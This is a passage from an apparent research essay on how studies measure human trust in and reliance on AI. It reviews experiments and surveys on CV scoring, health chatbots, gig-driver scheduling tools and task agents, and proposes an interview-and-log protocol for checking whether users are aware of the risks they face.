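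The researchers also measured "trusting behaviour" by how close participants stayed to the algorithm's score. On average, participants were 14.7 points away from accurate scores and 26.9 points away from inaccurate ones. This comparison is a misleading measure of trust, because a participant who ignored the algorithm and judged every CV correctly would be zero points away from the accurate scores and 40 points away from the inaccurate ones. She would seem to have trusted the algorithm fully and then lost faith in it, when she had never used it. Asking participants for a percentage before showing them the algorithm's score would have avoided the problem.

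The comparison between people with and without explanations doesn't have this flaw, because both groups saw the same CVs and scores. Its result was the most worrying: people who saw explanations stayed closer to the *inaccurate* scores, while for accurate scores the explanations made little difference. The explanations also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58) without helping them spot its errors. The Dagstuhl seminar's two measures of understanding would detect this gap.

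This result comes from an exploratory analysis. The paper reports *p* < 0.001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, but the reported *F*(1, 216) = 7.40 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.007, which is weaker evidence but still significant. Seeing explanations had almost no correlation with the trust ratings (−0.05 for accurate scores and −0.01 for inaccurate ones), so a study that measured trust only by questionnaire would have missed the effect.

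The study supports the claim that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers when people have nothing to lose. With real consequences, the effect might shrink because people would read the CVs more carefully, or grow if they were anxious and wanted something to justify their decision. Hunsicker and colleagues describe the danger as "overtrust" in high-risk settings, but their experiment provides no evidence about that.

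### Comparison with two studies that put money at stake

The mushroom experiment by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues and the baggage-screening experiment by Wang and colleagues make a useful contrast, because in both of them participants could expect to earn less if they went along with the AI's errors:

| Study | What an AI error could cost the participant | Questions about the stakes | What the results can support |
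| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventura and colleagues | Nothing, unless it made their estimate of the AI's accuracy worse than other people's | None listed | How good people thought the predictions were |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Nothing | Who was responsible for the consequences | Opinions of the algorithm, and how closely people followed it |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Points that supposedly affected up to £2 of their pay | None reported about how risky the penalties felt | Ratings and delegation under an announced penalty |
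| Wang and colleagues | A missed payment of 15 cents | Perceived risks and benefits, at the end | How the type of error affected checking and ratings |

The last two come closer to measuring trust, though the verdict on the first condition is "not shown" for both. A reader who thinks most people would mind losing £2 can reasonably give the mushroom experiment the benefit of the doubt, but has less reason to do so for the one with only 15 cents at stake.

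None of the four papers reports asking participants, before they rated the AI, whether its errors would be bad for them. Four studies can't show how common this omission is, but the question would have added little to the questionnaires. Ventura and colleagues had each person move 45 sliders, three for every lesion, and the answers overlapped so much that the researchers merged two of the three into one measure. They could have replaced the trustworthiness slider with a question about stakes and lost very little.

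## Checking vulnerability among people who use AI in daily life

In an experiment where following a wrong score costs participants 40p, the researcher knows what they could lose because she set the amount. People who use AI in daily life already have something at stake, so the researcher doesn't have to pay them a bonus or convince them that the losses are real. But she doesn't know what they could lose, and they may not know either.

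The researcher therefore also has to find out what an error could do to someone before asking how they see the risk. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A pharmacist can describe her exposure, which is what might happen if the chatbot is wrong (with some tablets, the combination can damage the kidneys). Her vulnerability depends on whether she had thought of that, and only she can say. The researcher needs both answers to find people who are in danger without knowing it.

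### Three people who could be harmed

The woman may know that chatbots make mistakes and that a mistake here could make her ill. She trusts the chatbot if she takes the ibuprofen anyway because she expects the answer to be right, and distrusts it if she rings the pharmacist because she thinks the answer may well be wrong.

Another woman with the same tablets gets the same answer but sees no danger. If she thinks chatbots can't be wrong, she fails the second condition. If she knows they make mistakes but believes ibuprofen is harmless, no answer seems bad for her, so she fails the first. In either case, she neither trusts nor distrusts the chatbot by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, although she faces the same risk as the woman who knows about it.

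The tablets might also belong to the woman's father, who takes whatever she hands him. He bears the loss if the answer is wrong, but he didn't choose the chatbot and may not know that she used one. Even if he knows, and worries enough to meet both conditions, he hasn't accepted the risk of using it, so by the definition he doesn't trust the chatbot, though he may trust his daughter.

Users who don't see the risk of relying on AI matter most for safety because they have no reason to protect themselves. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each asks a question where a wrong answer could harm them. Sixty see the risk, and half of those check the answer. The other 40 don't see it, so none of them check. If one answer in 20 is wrong and checking always catches the error, the expected number of uncaught errors is 1.5 among the 60 and two among the 40. The unaware users are 40% of the group but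 receive 57% of the uncaught errors.

We have better evidence about exposure than about awareness. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, 52–62% of users had received at least one health answer that the study classed as high-risk. Such answers were much more common for questions about symptoms, conditions and care (33–48%) than for general health information (8–12%). A high-risk answer may not have harmed anyone, and a chat history can't show whether the user believed it or also asked a doctor.

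In some health conversations, the person at risk was a dependent of the user. About 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a dependent, as did 9% in Pakistan and 6% in Brazil. For men, the figure was between 1% and 4%. A researcher who interviewed only account holders would miss these dependents, many of whom are presumably too young or too ill to have had any say.

### People whom others judge with an AI's help

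Employers and lenders also use AI to make decisions about people who didn't choose it. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to such a decision. Of the second group, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. The interviews lasted 50 minutes on average.

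Without any prompting about theory, interviewees named perceived risk and positive expectations as preconditions for trust. Some added that the task must be complex, because people who can easily judge a recommendation themselves don't need to trust it. This supports Jacovi and colleagues' claim about users who already know the answer.

The interviewees disagreed about what counts as a risk. Several mentioned health or money, but one had felt vulnerable to the dating app Tinder, whose recommendations the interviewee took to mean "that I am ugly". A researcher listing the possible outcomes of using a dating app might easily leave that out, so the open question is worth asking even when the subject seems trivial.

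People who had been judged with an AI's help complained mainly about their lack of influence. One felt "filtered out" and another felt like a statistic. They wanted to point out things the system had missed, or at least to know that an employer was using AI. The builders also wanted people to interact more with AI systems, but mostly so that users could explore recommendations and ask for explanations.

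The sample was only fourteen people, recruited partly through colleagues and friends, so it can't show how common these views are. At least four of the seven job, loan and service applicants also had a background in computing or engineering. But their complaints suggest that a trust rating is the wrong measure for people who can't refuse the system. An applicant who sends in her CV because every employer uses the same software may have something to gain and something to lose, and still think the software is hopeless.

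Manzini and colleagues describe a philosophical argument that when people can't judge the motives of those they deal with, and the two sides may have competing interests, the relationship should rest on assurances and guarantees that reduce the need for trust. This fits the applicant's case, where the protections might include an independent audit and a way to get a mistake corrected. The researcher can ask whether she knows about these protections and whether they work.

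### Gig drivers with their own earnings at stake

Field studies can compare several designs of a tool while people risk something of their own. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Missing Pieces* with drivers for ride and delivery platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. Their tool estimated what a driver could earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to work. Drivers who followed a poor recommendation could spend an evening earning little, but they were free to ignore it, and their payment for taking part didn't depend on following it.

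The researchers recruited 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. Each was to use the tool on seven days within a two-week period, and 33 completed all seven. Every day they received a schedule before work and answered questions about their trust and earnings afterwards. The researchers assigned them to four versions of the tool:

- a single estimate for the week, besides the hourly ones that everyone saw;
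- a separate estimate for each day;
- a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure;
- the same range with more cautious wording, about what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the tool's estimate on 49% of the days they reported on, exceeded it on 23% and fell short on 28%. They trusted the tool more on days when they earned at least as much as it estimated. The fitted difference in trust began at 0.54 points on a five-point scale and shrank by 0.12 points a day, so it was gone by the fifth day. With trust held constant, drivers were also about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool after a day when their earnings met or exceeded the estimate.

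Drivers who saw daily estimates or cautiously worded ranges were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool than those who saw the weekly estimate, but their trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower. In the main model, drivers' trust ratings didn't significantly predict whether they would keep relying on the tool (*p* = 0.39). So even when users have real stakes, their trust ratings may not match their behaviour.

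The measure of reliance makes this result less secure, however. It recorded whether drivers *intended* to use the tool at least as much the next day, and it counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as not relying on it. A driver who skipped the survey because they were tired of questionnaires would count as not relying on the tool, even if they liked the schedules. Each group also started with only about 13 drivers.

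An opening question measured how important it was to the drivers to earn some minimum amount, which comes close to the first condition for vulnerability. Those who rated this as more important also trusted the tool more before using it (*p* = 0.007), perhaps because they had more to gain from a good schedule. The drivers could see that estimates sometimes fell short, which is evidence for the second condition. But nobody asked them what they thought a bad recommendation would cost, and they would have found it hard to say because they couldn't know what they would have earned by working at other times.

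Seven drivers gave interviews afterwards. Two of them depended on driving as a main source of income, but one planned her day around looking at the schedule and the other hardly relied on it. Their stakes were similar, so they can't explain the difference. The researchers deliberately did not emphasise that the tool used AI, and its estimates were simple averages of past earnings. Some drivers may have thought of it as a timetable, and people don't usually attribute intent to a timetable.

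### What chatbot users think and whether they check

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. The other 947 said they did so some of the time. They most often looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave or looked at what other people had written on the subject.

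The 94.7% includes people who check only once in a while, and it can't show whether people check the answers that could hurt them. When respondents chose their reasons for checking from a list, 38.9% picked the importance of the subject, while 58.5% wanted to be sure of the facts for their own sake. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. Someone with that habit would miss plausible errors.

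Most respondents had reason to think a chatbot could be wrong. About 80% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, although 27% said this happened only rarely. For health advice, 79% thought it would be important to know when the chatbot was unsure of its answer, compared with 77% for legal advice, 72% for financial decisions and 42% for games and role play. These figures suggest that people see more at stake in health, law and money, but they only measure what people would like to know. The survey had no questions about whether respondents had acted on such advice, what they would have lost if it was wrong or how likely they thought it was to be wrong.

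Other parts of the research used imagined situations. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people an example conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and found that people were sceptical about the medical answers whatever confidence label or source came with them. But the participants weren't ill and hadn't asked the question themselves. Someone in pain at two in the morning may be less sceptical, or may have nobody else to ask.

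*LLMs for health* (2026) also used imagined scenarios. It gave participants ten statements about risk, such as that the chatbot "could leak private information", and averaged how strongly they agreed that each was a risk. The score therefore mixes the two conditions, and nearly everyone would agree that a leak *could* happen.

Unaware users may be in the most danger, and *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) suggests that telling them about errors may not be enough to protect them. In this two-week field study, 45 participants used ChatGPT or Claude for their own purposes, and three-quarters of them regularly asked for personal or life advice. A browser extension had a second AI check each answer for problems such as made-up facts or excessive confidence. The extension recorded the problems without showing them in the first week, and displayed a warning under the answer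 in the second.

The second AI flagged about 44% of the answers in the second week, but rated more than nine in ten of the problems as minor. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, and one realised that chatbots were wrong more often than expected. But the researchers found that greater awareness didn't necessarily lead to a visible change in behaviour.

This result has several possible explanations. The warnings may have been about things that didn't matter to the user, in which case ignoring them was sensible. They may also have been wrong, since the second AI agreed with human annotators only 75% of the time about whether a test conversation contained any problem (another human agreed 71% of the time). And two weeks is a short time to change a habit. But participants could earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, so they had more reason to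 read them than ordinary users would. A developer who adds warnings to a product shouldn't assume that users who learn about the risk will also check for it.

### Agents that act for the user

A chatbot's error harms people only if someone acts on it, but an AI agent can book the wrong flight or pay the wrong bill by itself. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online workers used an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step for six everyday tasks. Nine people in a pilot study had rated relying on the agent as riskier for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a repair than for setting an alarm, booking a flight and planning a trip.

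The study was a simulation in which no participant's money moved, and a failure cost them at most a few 5p bonuses. The results therefore show how people judged an agent handling imaginary savings. The model behind the agent, GPT-3.5, is also now old.

Participants who saw more risk in a task were less likely to trust the agent's plan (a correlation of −0.29). This may be because some people are more trusting in general, since those inclined to trust automation also tended to see less risk (−0.36). All three riskier tasks had flawed plans, but the flaws are a less likely explanation, because participants' trust was almost unrelated to the quality of the plan (0.06).

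In the currency task, people often missed a flaw in the plan. The task called for two transactions, but the plan combined them into one step, and the agent then carried out only one of the transactions. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the agent failed every time, yet between 80% and 89% of them had said they trusted the plan to produce the right result. Even at the execution stage, more than half said they trusted the process. If the money had been real, most of them would have been exposed to a loss they didn't expect.

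Taking part in planning or execution didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent. Of the 121 participants who were allowed to edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Some of the plans they edited were already perfect, and the average quality of those plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. So a user's correction doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, and it may make the plan worse.

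### A short protocol for a deployed product

A developer or outside researcher can do the check on a product already in use by combining interviews with the product's logs. She needs the users' consent for both. It is best to start from something the person really did, because people can remember an actual decision more easily than they can imagine a typical one. For each such occasion, an independent expert writes down what an error could have done and to whom, without seeing the user's answers. Soon afterwards, the researcher asks the user three questions:

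1. *"The last time you acted on this system's answer, or let it do something for you, what would have happened if it had been wrong?"* This is about the first condition. If the user mentions a bad outcome, the researcher asks who would have suffered and how much the user would have minded.
2. *"Did you think at the time that it might be wrong? Out of 100 cases like that one, how many do you think it gets wrong?"* This is about the second condition, and the first half can reveal that someone never thought about it.
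3. *"What else could you have done, and why did you go ahead?"* This shows whether the user had a choice, and whether she went ahead because she expected the system to be right or for some other reason, such as lack of time.

The third question has to be different for people who bear the consequences of someone else's use of AI: "Did you know that an AI was involved, could you have refused, and what could you do about a mistake?"

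If the expert names a serious harm that the user never mentions, the user is probably unaware of it. The researcher should tell the user about the danger after recording the answers. This will change how the person uses the product, so she should analyse only logs from before the interview.

Logs cover far more people than interviews can, but they record actions and not reasons:

| Signal in the log | What it may suggest | What it cannot show |
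| --- | --- | --- |
| The user opens a source | She wanted to check the answer or learn more | Whether she read the source or doubted the answer. If she opens nothing, she may have searched elsewhere. |
| The user undoes an action | She didn't want the result | Whether the AI made a mistake or she changed her mind. Errors she never noticed leave no trace, and some actions can't be undone. |
| The user refuses a permission | She saw some reason not to let the AI act | Whether she feared an error, cared about privacy or didn't understand the request. If she grants it, she may have had no other way to use the product. |

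Missing checks are especially hard to interpret. Looking things up online was the most common way of checking in Warren and colleagues' survey, and a chatbot's own log wouldn't record it. One of their interviewees took a "high confidence" label to mean that the system had already checked its answer and that there was no need to check it again.

Continued use without complaints is weak evidence of trust too. One builder in the interviews by Vereschak and colleagues was ready to conclude from it that "trust is not broken". Another pointed out that people may follow a system because they have no other solution.

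Even a user who has never opened a source, undone an action or refused a permission, and who tells the researcher that she doesn't check anywhere else either, may have any of three attitudes:

| Attitude | Would she mind an error? | Does she think one realistic? | Why does she go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She trusts the system | Yes | Yes | She expects it to be right this time. |
| She feels confident in it | Yes | No, or she has never thought about it | It hasn't occurred to her to do anything else, which is roughly what Luhmann means by confidence. |
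| She doesn't care | No | Perhaps | Nothing that matters to her depends on the answer. |

When the user trusts the system, the developer should find out whether it deserves her trust. The confident user needs to learn where it fails, preferably through examples from her own use. The user who doesn't care may need nothing, and more warnings would only annoy her. But the developer should compare her answer with the expert's before deciding that she needs nothing. If she says that a wrong answer about ibuprofen wouldn't have mattered, and the pharmacist says that it could have damaged her kidneys, she is unaware of the risk rather than indifferent to it.
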